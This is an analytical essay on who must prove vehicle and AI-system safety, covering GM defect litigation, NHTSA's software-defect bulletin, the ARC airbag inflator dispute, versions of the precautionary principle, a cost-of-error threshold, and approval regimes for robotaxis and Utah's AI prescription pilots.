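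Leventhal dissented in part. He would have let GM try to show that the failures were not dangerous, but he put the burden of proof on GM and thought its evidence far too weak. The expert had relied on 64 confirmed failures in GM's files, two of which had led to accidents. But sales of spare parts suggested thousands of failures, and GM had waited for complaints instead of asking its dealers and customers what had happened.

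Even a representative sample of that size would have left a lot of doubt. Two accidents in 64 failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true accident rate of about 10%. GM's expert expected roughly 250 more failures, so there could have been 25 more accidents rather than the eight his ratio implied.

Leventhal also gave weight to a single failure, in which a driver named Karen Arbuckle lost steering in her 1960 Cadillac while turning at 10 to 15 mph. GM's experts maintained that the arms broke almost only under the high stress of slower maneuvers. Arbuckle's case was strong evidence against that claim because the failure happened at lower stress, but it could not show how often such failures happened.

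The Carburetors case concerned a metal plug that could come loose in some 1965 and 1966 Chevrolets and Buicks and spill gasoline into the engine compartment. GM admitted the defect and acknowledged at least 665 fires. Its analyst predicted no more than three further injuries, but Judge Wright (1977) wrote in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries was unreasonably large for a defect this dangerous.

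Wright had reason to distrust reassuring forecasts. NHTSA had decided against an order years earlier because information from GM pointed to a substantial fall in failures. That forecast proved wrong, and NHTSA did not issue its order until 1974. If a company could then avoid an order because most of the fires had already happened, it would benefit from delay.

Both 1977 decisions required GM only to write to owners, not to repair their cars, and Wright stressed how little he was asking of the company. A modern recall includes a free repair, which can cost far more than a letter. Leventhal had said in the Wheels case that judges should strike a commonsense balance between safety benefits and cost, so a company could now argue that a few expected injuries do not justify an expensive repair. That argument is weaker when the fault is a plain assembly mistake, as it was with the plugs.

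### The spinning X-car

In January 1983 NHTSA announced an initial finding that many of GM's 1980 X-cars, a range of front-wheel-drive models, had defective brakes. It said the rear wheels locked too early when the driver braked, which can make a car spin. The agency gave television networks a film of an X-car spinning, and about 53 million people saw it. The government sued that August to make GM recall every 1980 X-car.

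Twelve drivers each testified that their car had swung round more than once under moderate braking. Another 41 gave similar accounts in depositions. An NHTSA engineer read 109 written declarations and judged three-quarters of them consistent with rear wheels locking. A statistician projected from this sample that over 1,400 of the complaints NHTSA held were consistent with the fault. The government's statistician had estimated a similar number of broken wheels in the earlier case, but the government lost this one at trial and on appeal.

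The government lost *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987) because any car, even one without a defect, can skid if the driver brakes too hard for the road. Skids therefore differ from broken wheels, and the government had to show that these skids would not have happened without a defect. Judge Jackson, who tried the case, held that drivers could describe what had happened to them but could not tell whether their brakes were responsible. More than four-fifths of the reported skids had happened on wet, snowy or icy roads.

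On appeal, Judge Starr (1988) explained in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* that the trial court had treated the complaints as enough to make GM produce evidence of other causes. The burden of persuasion stayed with the government, whereas in the Wheels case proof of enough failures had shifted that burden to GM.

GM answered mainly with comparative tests. The two sides tested 302 X-cars, including 71 that had drawn complaints, and 528 cars from other manufacturers. The tests showed that the X-cars' rear wheels were no more likely to lock than those of other cars, and NHTSA's own tests showed the same. No one could recreate the reported incidents under controlled conditions.

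The government objected that tests could not prove that thousands of skids had never happened. Starr agreed that the skids had happened, and used the tests to judge whether the car or something else was the more likely cause. If sound cars skid in the same way, a skid alone is weak evidence of a brake defect.

The government's own comparison was that the X-car had drawn more complaints of this kind than any other car in NHTSA's history. But the broadcast of NHTSA's film made that evidence unreliable. NHTSA did not tell the networks that the driver in the film was on a slippery surface and had instructions not to steer or ease off the brakes. GM and NHTSA received more reports of skidding in the two weeks after the broadcast than in the previous three and a half years. Of the sampled complaints that NHTSA classed as consistent with the fault, 91% mentioned the publicity.

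Before the broadcast, GM and NHTSA had only 124 complaints about the 611,651 cars whose brakes GM's recalls had left unchanged. That was about one for every 4,900 cars, slightly below the rate for older Dodge and Plymouth models that NHTSA had investigated without finding a defect. NHTSA has since adopted a policy of disclosing the test conditions whenever it releases such a film.

The comparison did leave out the manual-transmission models, all of which GM had already recalled and which drew almost nine times as many complaints per car as the automatics. GM's records showed that the more aggressive early brake designs caused most of the reported problems. The government might have done better with a claim about those designs alone. But it had set out to prove a defect in the whole class, and Starr would not let it switch to a narrower claim after it lost.

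Even a large number of reports may not establish whether a vehicle is defective. NHTSA had over 23,000 reports of Fords slipping from park into reverse, but it settled without a recall, partly because the driver's actions seemed critical to the incidents and a defect would have been very hard to prove. The D.C. Circuit upheld the settlement in 1982.

Assigning the burden to the government also slows the decision. The X-car trial took 113 days in court, and almost four years passed between the complaint and Jackson's ruling. Meanwhile, the disputed cars stayed on the road. Under California's order against Waymo, by contrast, the cars must stay off freeways while the company gathers its proof.

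### Software faults that have not yet caused a failure

NHTSA (2016) applied these cases to automated driving in an enforcement bulletin. It treats software, including later updates, as vehicle equipment that can be defective. If nobody knows why a system fails, the agency relies on the record of failures, as in the Wheels case. But if engineers know the cause of a software hazard, NHTSA considers it a defect even if no vehicle has failed yet.

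Suppose engineers discover that a car's software cannot detect a school bus's stop arm when the sun is directly behind it. NHTSA would consider this a defect as soon as the engineers confirmed the cause, even if no car had encountered a bus in that light. The agency would still have to show that the defect poses an unreasonable risk, which depends on likely future harm. If the hazard is severe, the agency considers a very small number of expected injuries enough.

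This makes sense for software because every car with the same version has the same fault. If officials know what will trigger it, they would learn little more about the cause by waiting for failures, and more people would be injured.

The court decisions support the bulletin less firmly than its wording suggests. The bulletin cites Wheels and Carburetors for the point about known causes, but wheels had broken in one case and engines had burned in the other, so neither court had to rule on a fault that had never caused a failure. Leventhal came closer in the Pitman Arms case, writing that tests could identify a systematic defect if they showed that failure was likely in ordinary driving. He was dissenting in part, though the majority said it agreed with much of his opinion.

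The bulletin also quotes Leventhal for the idea that a systematic defect is on its face an unreasonable risk, but doesn't mention at that point that the quote comes from a partial dissent. He meant this as a presumption that the company could rebut.

The bulletin has no legal force, and NHTSA reserved the right to revise it without notice. It is unclear whether the agency still agrees with all of it. Waymo's recalls show that companies still report faulty driving software as a safety defect. But those recalls followed real incidents, so they did not test NHTSA's view of faults that have not yet caused one. If NHTSA withdrew the bulletin, the Act and the four GM cases would still apply.

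NHTSA builds on Leventhal's rule about foreseeable abuse when it warns that a driver-assistance system may pose an unreasonable risk if it lets drivers hand over control but doesn't adequately account for their being distracted when they need to take it back. Tesla therefore could not answer the Dawn Project's school-bus tests just by saying that an attentive driver would have braked, because it would also have to consider how many drivers stop paying attention.

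### Nine ruptures among 50 million inflators

The dispute over ARC Automotive's airbag inflators tests how few failures can be enough. An inflator is a metal canister that fills the airbag with gas in a crash. According to CBT News, NHTSA believes that welding debris can block the canister's vent, so pressure builds until the canister explodes and throws metal at the people in the car.

NHTSA began investigating in 2015. ABC News' *US stands by decision that 50 million air bag inflators are dangerous* reports that the agency asked ARC to recall the inflators in April 2023 and that the company refused to carry out a full recall. NHTSA first estimated the number of inflators at 67 million and later lowered the estimate to about 50 million. Insurance Journal (2023) reports seven confirmed US ruptures in the vehicles concerned, with seven injuries and one death. Claims Journal (2024) later reported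 at least nine ruptures that caused injuries between 2009 and March 2023, two of them fatal.

ARC objected that nobody had confirmed welding debris as the root cause. NHTSA answered that the evidence identified a likely cause and that the objection was no reason to delay a recall. The Wheels decision favors NHTSA on that point. An airbag inflator rupture, unlike a skid, also can't be explained by an ordinary driving mistake.

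A rupture proves much less about the other 50 million inflators than about the one that ruptured. In December 2024, NHTSA decided to investigate further. Claims Journal's *US Backs Off Effort to Recall About 50 Million Air Bag Parts* (2024) reports that the agency reconsidered after comments about manufacturing differences between plants. If the debris came from particular production lines, most of the inflators may be sound.

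Fortune (2024) reports that NHTSA planned to send ARC and the carmakers more questions and might ask for public comment again before any final decision. Sidley's *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades* describes an April 2026 order against a different product as the agency's first in decades, so NHTSA had not ordered ARC to recall the inflators by late that month.

Some of the carmakers' evidence is weaker than it seems. Fiat Chrysler had 4.9 million older cars with ARC inflators and reported no rupture that fitted NHTSA's theory. But at a rate of nine ruptures in 50 million inflators, a group that size with one inflator per car would have about a 41% chance of no ruptures. Fiat Chrysler also had a rupture in 2009, which it attributed to a unique cause.

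Dividing the nine ruptures by all 50 million inflators sold also understates the danger to someone whose airbag deploys. An inflator can show this fault only when it fires, and most never fire. If 2.5 million had fired (an invented number), nine ruptures would be about one in 280,000 deployments, which is still rare but 20 times the rate per inflator sold.

Cost is ARC's best argument. At the past rate of nine ruptures in about 14 years, there would be six or seven more in the next ten. If each replacement cost $100, an invented figure, recalling every inflator would cost $5 billion, or nearly $800 million for each rupture prevented. At the same price, replacing one inflator in each of the almost one million vehicles GM has recalled would cost about a fiftieth as much. A narrow recall would be better if officials knew which inflators had the fault, but they can't identify those without knowing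 the cause.

NHTSA's April 2026 order covered replacement inflators marked DTN60DB, which were probably imported illegally. NHTSA's *Final Decision* lists 12 ruptures, ten deaths and two severe injuries since May 2023. By September the toll was 11 deaths and three severe injuries, according to News 12's *Deadly replacement air bags may not show up in VIN recall searches* (2026). NHTSA could not estimate how many of these inflators were in the country and did not give an engineering explanation for the ruptures. The Chinese company whose name appears to be on the inflators said they might be counterfeit and that other parts could have caused the deaths. NHTSA cited autopsies that traced the injuries to the ruptured inflators.

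The agency noted that every one of these inflators known to have been in a crash had ruptured. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody would normally open an airbag that had worked and report the marking inside. Even so, the case for banning sales was strong, since the part had caused ten deaths in three years and had no legitimate supply chain, and the ban did little harm to honest companies.

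### When a few cases are enough

| Dispute | Event | Cause | Evidence of failures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | Wheel breaks | Disputed | 436 reported by 160 owners | GM had to prove gross abuse |
| Pitman Arms | Driver loses steering | Admitted defect | Sales of 26,424 spare parts | Government won |
| Carburetors | Engine fire | Admitted assembly fault | At least 665 fires | Government won |
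| X-Cars | Skid | None found | Over 1,400 complaints | GM won |
| ARC | Inflator explodes | Probably welding debris | At least nine ruptures | No recall order by late April 2026 |
| DTN60DB | Inflator explodes | Not identified | 12 ruptures | Recall ordered |

The results of these disputes suggest a single rule, though no judge stated one for all of them. The government needs few failures as evidence if engineers know the cause, or if the event would hardly ever happen to a sound vehicle. If such events also happen to sound vehicles, the government must show that they are more frequent in the suspect model or that tests reveal a difference. ARC qualifies this rule, because a few unmistakable failures may not show how many other parts have the same fault.

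A crash in which another driver rear-ends a stationary robotaxi is like a skid, because it has more than one possible cause. The robotaxi may stop where people do not expect it to, or the other driver may just have been careless. Officials would need to know how often human drivers are rear-ended while stopped on the same streets. Driving past a stopped school bus is much more like a broken wheel, because a car that worked as intended would have waited.

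The fact that human drivers also pass school buses carries less weight in defect law than it might seem. In the X-Cars case, the driver's mistakes were not the vehicle's fault, and GM won partly because those mistakes could explain the skids. In a driverless car, the software does the driving, so an error that would once have been the driver's becomes part of the vehicle's performance.

### A low crash rate as a defence

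GM also defended the X-car with statistics showing that it was in no more accidents than similar cars, and usually in fewer. Jackson accepted these statistics when he ruled, in the alternative, that even a defective X-car would not pose an unreasonable risk. He considered how severe the harm was, how often it happened compared with other cars, how much a remedy would cost, and how much it would reduce safety.

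The government replied that locked rear wheels were rare and that the many accidents caused by driver error would hide their effect. Starr called the arguments on this question substantial but did not decide it, so the appeal gives companies no firm authority for a defence based on crash rates.

The government's point is sound for overall rates. In the invented fleet described earlier, injuries to road workers lowered the reduction in injury crashes only from 82% to 81.8%. An alleged fault is easier to detect in rates that cover only the kinds of accident it would cause, so GM's figures were better evidence. They included separate rates for skidding accidents and for accidents on wet or snowy roads. The Michigan figures also covered skids that ended in a side impact, which is more likely when a car spins.

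The 1977 decisions make such a defence much harder when the company admits a dangerous fault. GM lost its case over broken pitman arms in Cadillacs even though there were no documented injuries. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would not show that software that drives past school buses is free of defects.

A low crash rate could matter more to the choice of remedy. Jackson doubted that GM should change the X-car's brakes, because locking the front wheels earlier would lengthen stopping distances. A robotaxi company could argue that a hasty fix would make its cars brake for harmless lights and cause more rear-end collisions. To prove that, it would need test results for the proposed fix. If officials wanted the whole fleet off the road until the fix was ready, the company's average crash rate would become relevant, because some of its passengers would travel with human drivers in the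 meantime.

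## Precaution and approval before use

A prior approval rule forbids an activity until an authority is satisfied that it is safe enough, which reverses the approach of US vehicle defect law. Supporters often defend such rules with the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should guard against a serious danger before anyone has proved it is real.

### Versions of the precautionary principle

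The precautionary principle has no agreed wording. *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe* (Wiener and Rogers, 2002) cites a scholar who counted 19 interpretations. It groups the main ones into three versions, which place very different burdens on a company.

The mildest version of the precautionary principle is that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Governments adopted it in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. It allows officials to act on incomplete evidence but doesn't require them to. This version was enough for California's DMV to restrict Waymo before one of its cars had injured a road worker.

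A stronger version is that uncertainty justifies action, so officials should take precautions against a credible threat of harm even if nobody has fully established the cause. Wiener and Rogers point out that officials who don't know what causes a harm may not know which measure would prevent it.

The most demanding version forbids an activity until its proponent proves that it is safe. Unlike the two milder versions, it shifts the burden of persuasion.

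In January 1998, 32 scientists, scholars, activists and treaty negotiators met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and endorsed both stronger versions. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The participants wanted precautionary measures whenever an activity threatened health or the environment, and they placed the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. They did not set a standard of proof or say what the proponent had to prove.

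That omission matters a great deal. When SEHN announced the statement, it wrote that those responsible for an activity must "vouch for its harmlessness". No robotaxi company could establish such an absolute claim, because any large fleet will eventually hurt someone. If the company had to show only that its cars were no more dangerous than a careful human driver, the burden would be heavy but possible to meet.

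The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) allows officials to invoke the principle only after they have identified a possible harm and evaluated the science as fully as they can. Their measures must be proportionate, take account of costs and benefits, and not aim at zero risk. The Commission accepted that prior approval of drugs, pesticides and food additives reverses the burden of proof, since the law treats these products as hazardous until businesses show otherwise. It refused to make this a general rule, so for most other products consumers or officials may have to demonstrate the danger, and legislators decide case by case whether to shift the burden.

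According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015), most experts agree that the precautionary principle does not in itself call for bans or a reversed burden of proof. A critic who wants a company to prove that its system is safe therefore needs a further argument about that system and what it could do.

The Commission also ties the length of a precautionary measure to the state of knowledge rather than to a date, much as California did with Waymo's freeway restriction. Open-ended measures can become permanent if nobody does the research that would end them. The Commission's text allows for this problem by permitting the exceptional use of an unapproved substance for tests and by ruling out tight budgets as an excuse for excessive delay in reviewing trade measures on food safety.

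### A threshold based on the costs of error

An authority can make two mistakes. It can permit a system that turns out to be unsafe, or restrict one that turns out to be safe. Let P be the cost of wrongly permitting the system, R the cost of wrongly restricting it, and q the probability that it is unsafe. Permission then has an expected cost of qP, and restriction has an expected cost of (1 − q)R. Restriction is the cheaper choice when qP > (1 − q)R, which rearranges to

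q > R/(R + P).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which matches the usual civil standard of proof. If wrongly permitting the system is nine times as bad as wrongly restricting it, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The company then has to convince officials that the system is at least 90% likely to be safe. Courts can justify a high standard for criminal convictions in the same way, because most people think it is much worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one.

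The formula treats fleet statistics and recurring failures separately. Suppose Waymo returns to the DMV with a new repair for the closed-lane fault, and six months of freeway driving would prevent 0.1 serious injuries in ordinary traffic. If the repair has failed, the cars would also seriously injure one road worker. P is then 0.9 injuries, R is 0.1, and the threshold is 10%. If the cars prevented 0.5 injuries instead, P and R would both be 0.5 and the threshold would rise to 50%. Preventing more injuries in ordinary traffic can therefore justify accepting a higher risk that the repair has failed, but it doesn't make the repair more likely to work.

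The amount of evidence the company needs depends on officials' initial estimate of q, the probability that the repair failed. If they think failure and success are equally likely, q starts at 50%. This example assumes that an unrepaired car enters one in 20 of the closures it meets, that a repaired car enters none, and that the encounters are independent. Each clean closure then reduces the odds of a failed repair by 5%, and q falls below 10% after 43 of them. If P were 99 times R, the threshold would be 1% and the company would need 90 clean closures. Making P 11 times as large therefore only about doubles the evidence required.

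### Where the threshold breaks down

The calculation needs a value for q, which may not exist. Wiener and Rogers compare death by lightning with death from mobile-phone radiation. Both may be improbable, but when they wrote, scientists were unsure whether phones caused brain tumours. If engineers can say only that q is somewhere between 2% and 30%, they can't tell whether it is above or below a threshold of 10%.

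One alternative is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, but it would make officials restrict a system whenever P exceeded R, even if the chance of harm were one in a million. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits it to cases in which nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution requires little sacrifice and is certain to avert a catastrophe, and every alternative might lead to one. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that many other rules would give the same answer in such easy cases. A regulator can often do better by asking why q is unknown. If the company could narrow the range with tests it hasn't run, that is a good reason to give it the burden of production.

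The formula also treats each decision as final. For example, a system might have a 5% probability of being unsafe, with a loss of 9 from permitting an unsafe system (P) and a loss of 1 from never using a safe one (R). Permission then has an expected loss of 0.45 and permanent restriction 0.95, so the formula favors permission. But if six months of testing would show whether the system is safe, and delaying a safe system would lose only a tenth of R, waiting has an expected loss of 0.095, lower than either.

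The case for waiting is strongest when a mistake would be irreversible, because officials can lift a restriction later but can't undo a death. Waiting loses this advantage if officials are unlikely to learn anything from the tests. Delay can also do irreversible harm, since people who would have benefited from the safer system die in ordinary crashes in the meantime.

People may also disagree about how bad each mistake would be. If a company thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, its threshold is 50%. If a road workers' union thinks that wrongly permitting the cars is 49 times worse, its threshold is 2%. If a system had a 10% chance of being unsafe, the company would permit it and the union would refuse, even if they agreed on all the facts. The workers would also bear most of P and the passengers most of R, and adding the two together ignores the complaints of whichever group loses.

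Wiener and Rogers note that restrictions can have side effects that harm health. They therefore reject the argument that wrongful permission leads to deaths while wrongful restriction only costs money, which some advocates of precaution use to try to settle the dispute.

### Whether strict precaution forbids everything

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) accepts the mild version of the principle, which he considers useful against companies that demand certainty before anyone regulates them. He objects to a strict version that requires officials to regulate whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that this version gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including inaction.

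Drug approval is his most familiar example. A regulator who demands long trials protects patients from dangerous drugs, but other patients die while they wait for good ones. If precaution means avoiding any step that might kill someone, it rules out both quick and slow approval.

Sunstein also discusses a proposal to cut the limit on arsenic in US drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion, which would have cost over $200 million a year and saved between five and 112 lives. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency feared that the cost would close some local water systems and push people towards private wells, which could contain even more arsenic. One disputed estimate is that every $7.25 million of regulatory spending causes one death, because people's health suffers when they become poorer. At that rate, the new limit would cause about 28 deaths a year, more than the low estimate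 of lives saved but far fewer than the high one.

Sunstein thinks strict precaution seems workable only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice what they might lose from a new technology more than what they might gain, and they give extra weight to dangers that come easily to mind. For example, people tend to remember a video of a robotaxi driving between cones but usually don't notice when a robotaxi avoids a crash.

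His objection defeats any rule that requires the absence of risk. Such a rule would forbid robotaxis on freeways because they might hit a road worker, but it would also forbid keeping them off because some passengers would then travel with human drivers, who also pose a risk. The objection is much weaker against prior approval with an attainable standard. A burden of proof always produces a decision, even when doubt remains, but officials still have to justify favoring the status quo. Wiener and Rogers note that regulation is also a human activity, so under the strictest version, proponents of a regulation would first have to prove it safe.

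Critics argue that the mild version of the precautionary principle is trivial and that the strict version contradicts itself. Steel calls this the dilemma objection. Some defenders reply that the principle should apply only to risks supported by a minimum amount of evidence. Steel considers this reply inadequate because the evidence for a precaution's side effects may also meet that minimum.

He replies that a precaution must be proportionate, which he judges by two tests. A precaution fails the consistency test if the rule that justifies it also counts against it. He then applies the efficiency test, which is to choose the least costly of those that remain.

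The invented fleet from the earlier sections shows how the tests work. After moving to roads with more roadworks, it has 40 injury crashes a year where human drivers would have 200, and four of the 40 injure road workers. Suppose officials reject any practice that adds at least one injury a year. Letting the cars drive through closures adds four, so the officials have to act. Banning the fleet would add about 160 injury crashes, so the same rule forbids a ban. Keeping the cars away from planned closures might lengthen other trips and add 0.2 injuries, so this precaution passes. If driving slowly near cones would prevent the same injuries at a lower cost, the efficiency test favors slower driving.

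Steel's tests remove the contradiction, but officials still have to choose the rule. If they set the limit at 0.1 injuries instead of one, avoiding planned closures would also fail. Steel lets them adjust the required evidence, the level of harm and the response to each case, so much of the argument is again about the costs in the threshold formula. Sunstein anticipated this, allowing that defenders could amend the principle to avoid paralysis but thinking it would then increasingly resemble ordinary weighing of risks. Steel keeps one distinctive requirement, that officials must not compare options in a way that makes scientific uncertainty a reason for continual delay.

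### The cost of waiting for near-perfect cars

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a study for RAND, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves tried to estimate how many people would die if governments waited for much safer self-driving cars. They compared a policy that allows the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* reports that they compared the policies in 500 scenarios, with different assumptions about when the cars arrive, how fast people adopt them and how quickly they improve.

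Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that the permissive policy could save thousands more lives than waiting over 15 years, and possibly hundreds of thousands more over 30. The permissive policy did better in nearly all the short-term comparisons. In the long term, waiting had similar results at best, and in some scenarios it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

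These comparisons depend on their stated assumptions. In its description of the *Enemy of Good* (2017) scenario tool, RAND acknowledges that the future performance and adoption of the cars are deeply uncertain. The assumption that matters most is how much safer the cars are, as a simplified example shows. Suppose US road deaths would otherwise stay at 40,000 a year and self-driving cars do a tenth of all driving. If the cars are 10% safer, they save 400 lives a year, and if they are 90% safer, they save 3,600.

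Now suppose that early introduction makes the cars 90% safer after ten years, while waiting delays that improvement until year 15. Over those 15 years, early introduction saves 22,000 lives, of which 18,000 come from the faster improvement. If companies could improve the cars just as quickly in private testing, early introduction would save only the other 4,000. The result depends heavily on how much companies learn from public use that they couldn't learn otherwise. Improvement may also not be steady, as the school-bus fault in Waymo's August 2025 software showed.

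The permissive policy also assumes that the first cars are 10% safer. By Kalra and Paddock's method, such a fleet would have to drive about 50 billion miles for an 80% chance of proving this from deaths alone. If the early cars were instead 10% more dangerous, they would cause 4,000 additional deaths in the first ten years of the example, rather than preventing that many. Injury data could reveal the mistake much sooner if companies had to report injuries, but officials would also need the power to restrict the fleet in response.

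The study is therefore an argument for requiring only a modest level of safety, which is a separate question from how strong the evidence must be that a fleet has reached that level. It also has little bearing on a temporary restriction like California's, because Kalra and Groves compared policies that hold back a whole technology for years, while the DMV took one company's cars off one kind of road until the company corrected a fault.

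### Who must show what under existing rules

US drug law has one of the oldest and strictest systems of prior approval. Under a 1938 law, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling the drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object in time. In 1962 Congress required companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a drug and to show with "substantial evidence" that it works. Both requirements still apply, and the FDA must refuse a drug if it lacks enough information to tell whether the drug is safe. Officials need new evidence to withdraw an approved drug on safety grounds, but they don't have to prove that the drug is dangerous. They only have to show that, given the new evidence, the drug is no longer proven safe.

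Even this system leaves rare dangers undetected. If 3,000 patients take a drug in trials and none has a particular reaction, the reaction could still affect up to one patient in 1,000. The FDA also accepts serious side effects if a drug's benefits are large enough, so a company never has to prove that its product is harmless.

The Supreme Court's benzene decision of 1980 put the burden of proof on the government. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the workplace limit for benzene, a cause of leukaemia, from ten parts per million to one. Wiener and Rogers summarize the ruling as a requirement that the agency demonstrate a "significant risk" before regulating. The leading opinion, which represented the views of only four of the nine justices, required OSHA to show that workers more likely than not faced a significant risk under the old limit.

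The agency can meet this standard even if the risk to each worker is far below 50%, as long as it shows that the risk is probably large enough to matter. The opinion gave a one in 1,000 chance of death as an example of a risk that a reasonable person might consider significant. It also let the agency make cautious assumptions. In 1987 OSHA adopted the one-part limit again, this time with an estimate of the risk. In the seven years between the ruling and the new limit, workers could legally be exposed to ten times as much benzene, which is a drawback of placing the burden of proof on the agency. The decision still shapes how OSHA justifies its health standards.

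California divides the approval of driverless taxis between two agencies. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the DMV issues a permit to deploy the cars if it is satisfied that they do not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. To charge fares for driverless rides, a company also needs the commission to approve its passenger safety plan.

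The division can make it harder for critics to have their evidence considered. In November 2025 the DMV let Waymo expand into more of the state, and the company then asked the commission to approve an updated plan. San Diego's public transport agency protested that Waymo's cars could stop and block buses or trolley tracks, and gave a December 2025 power outage in San Francisco as an example. In August 2026 the commission's staff approved the plan and ruled that the protest was outside their authority because the DMV is responsible for safe operation on public roads. A critic with relevant evidence can therefore fail to meet the burden of production by presenting it to the wrong agency.

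The DMV has also revised what companies must submit. Each applicant has to describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, written after a last round of comments in early 2026, the department says it does not require all the supporting evidence, which may be long and highly technical. It recognises that no single safety standard covers automated driving, so companies have to explain which standards and methods they used. The department can ask for details later if a car is involved in an incident. This saves work for both sides, but it weakens the burden of persuasion, because the department may miss a flaw in a well-written summary that an engineer would find in the test results.

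Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is more specific. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the country's roads safer overall. A fleet that only outperformed an average that includes drunk drivers could therefore fall short. To be authorised, a vehicle must also be able to drive itself with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law, so repeatedly passing stopped school buses would count against it even if nobody were hurt. The Act makes it a crime for a company to withhold certain safety information or give false information, which addresses the kind of omission that Cruise made. As of 2025, the government did not plan to put the full system into operation until the second half of 2027, though it planned to issue permits for small passenger pilots from spring 2026.

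Britain, the European Union and many other countries use UN rules that require official approval before sale. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's attention. The company must show that the system will not cause reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. Negotiators set June 2026 as the target for a vote on a broader UN regulation for automated driving.

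The EU has had rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. A company must demonstrate that its system is free of unreasonable risk, and the rules include a limit of one death per ten million hours of driving as a guide. At an average of 25 mph, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well below the US rate of 1.09. By the 3/n rule, the company would need 30 million hours without a death to show by driving alone that its system meets the limit. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would take over eight years to do this, and the EU originally allowed only 1,500 cars of each type a year. Officials who approve such a car therefore have to rely mostly on its design, simulations and staged tests.

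| Rule | Who has the burden | What they must show | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug approval | Company | The drug is safe enough for its use and works | In force |
| Benzene decision | Government | Workers probably face a significant risk | Still a precedent for OSHA |
| California driverless permits | Company | No unreasonable risk | In use, with revised application rules |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Company | The vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | Law since 2024, full system planned for 2027 |
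| UN Regulation No. 157 | Company | No foreseeable and preventable collisions | In force, broader rules due for a vote in June |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | Company | No unreasonable risk | In force since 2022 |

Wiener and Rogers found that the United States had been stricter than Europe about new drugs and about mad cow disease in blood donations, while Europe had been stricter about hormones in beef. The differences do not reflect a general American preference for risk or European preference for caution.

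### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah officials approved an AI system in stages instead of making a single decision to permit or refuse it. In October 2026 the state let Nolla Health, a health technology company, use AI to write patients' first prescriptions for acne. The pilot lasts one year and is limited to treatments applied to the skin (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a sample each week (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

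The threshold formula helps explain why the state could permit the system before it had a record. While a doctor approves each prescription, an unsafe one should never reach a patient, so wrongly permitting the pilot would do very little harm. The harm could be greater from the 101st patient on, because a patient may already be using the cream when the doctor finds a mistake. Even then, the wrong acne cream will usually do less harm than the wrong heart medicine.

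If the doctor finds no unsafe prescriptions among the first 100 patients, the AI's true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If the doctor still finds none after 500 patients, that limit falls to about 0.6%, or 60 unsafe prescriptions for every 10,000 patients. Both limits assume that the doctor catches every mistake. But a doctor who has approved 80 good prescriptions in a row may read the next one less carefully. If the doctor catches only four mistakes in five, the limits rise to about 3.7% and 0.75%.

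A clean record would also reveal little about unusual patients. Suppose 2% of the people who use the service have another skin condition that looks like acne. About ten of the first 500 patients would have it, and even if the AI handled all ten correctly, it could still fail in up to 26% of such cases. Utah could learn more, without putting any patient at risk, by testing the AI on photographs and medical histories of patients whose diagnosis is already known. As in the staged driving tests, 59 cases of the condition without a failure would put the failure rate for that condition below 5%. Utah could also repeat the test whenever Nolla changed its software.

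An earlier pilot in the state required more review. In that pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions, including high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors review the AI's output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000. If they found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 1.2% after the first 250 patients and 0.24% after all 1,250. The stricter review makes sense because a mistake with these drugs can be much more serious, although each patient already has a prescription from a licensed professional.

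Doctronic emphasizes the harm of restriction. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, its co-founder said that patients not taking their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. Even if that figure is right, it greatly overestimates R for this pilot, because patients also stop taking medicines due to side effects, price or forgetfulness, and an easier renewal doesn't solve those problems.

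The weekly samples in the acne pilot will show whether the AI is getting worse, but perhaps slowly. If it treated 200 patients a week, a doctor checked ten of them, and 1% of the prescriptions were unsafe, each week's sample would have about a 10% chance of including an unsafe one. The doctor would take about ten weeks on average to find the problem, and by then around 20 patients would have received an unsafe prescription. A larger sample would find it sooner. When the doctor finds one, the state could go back to requiring approval of every prescription until Nolla shows that it has corrected the cause. Patients could keep using the service in the meantime, and Nolla would have the burden of persuasion.

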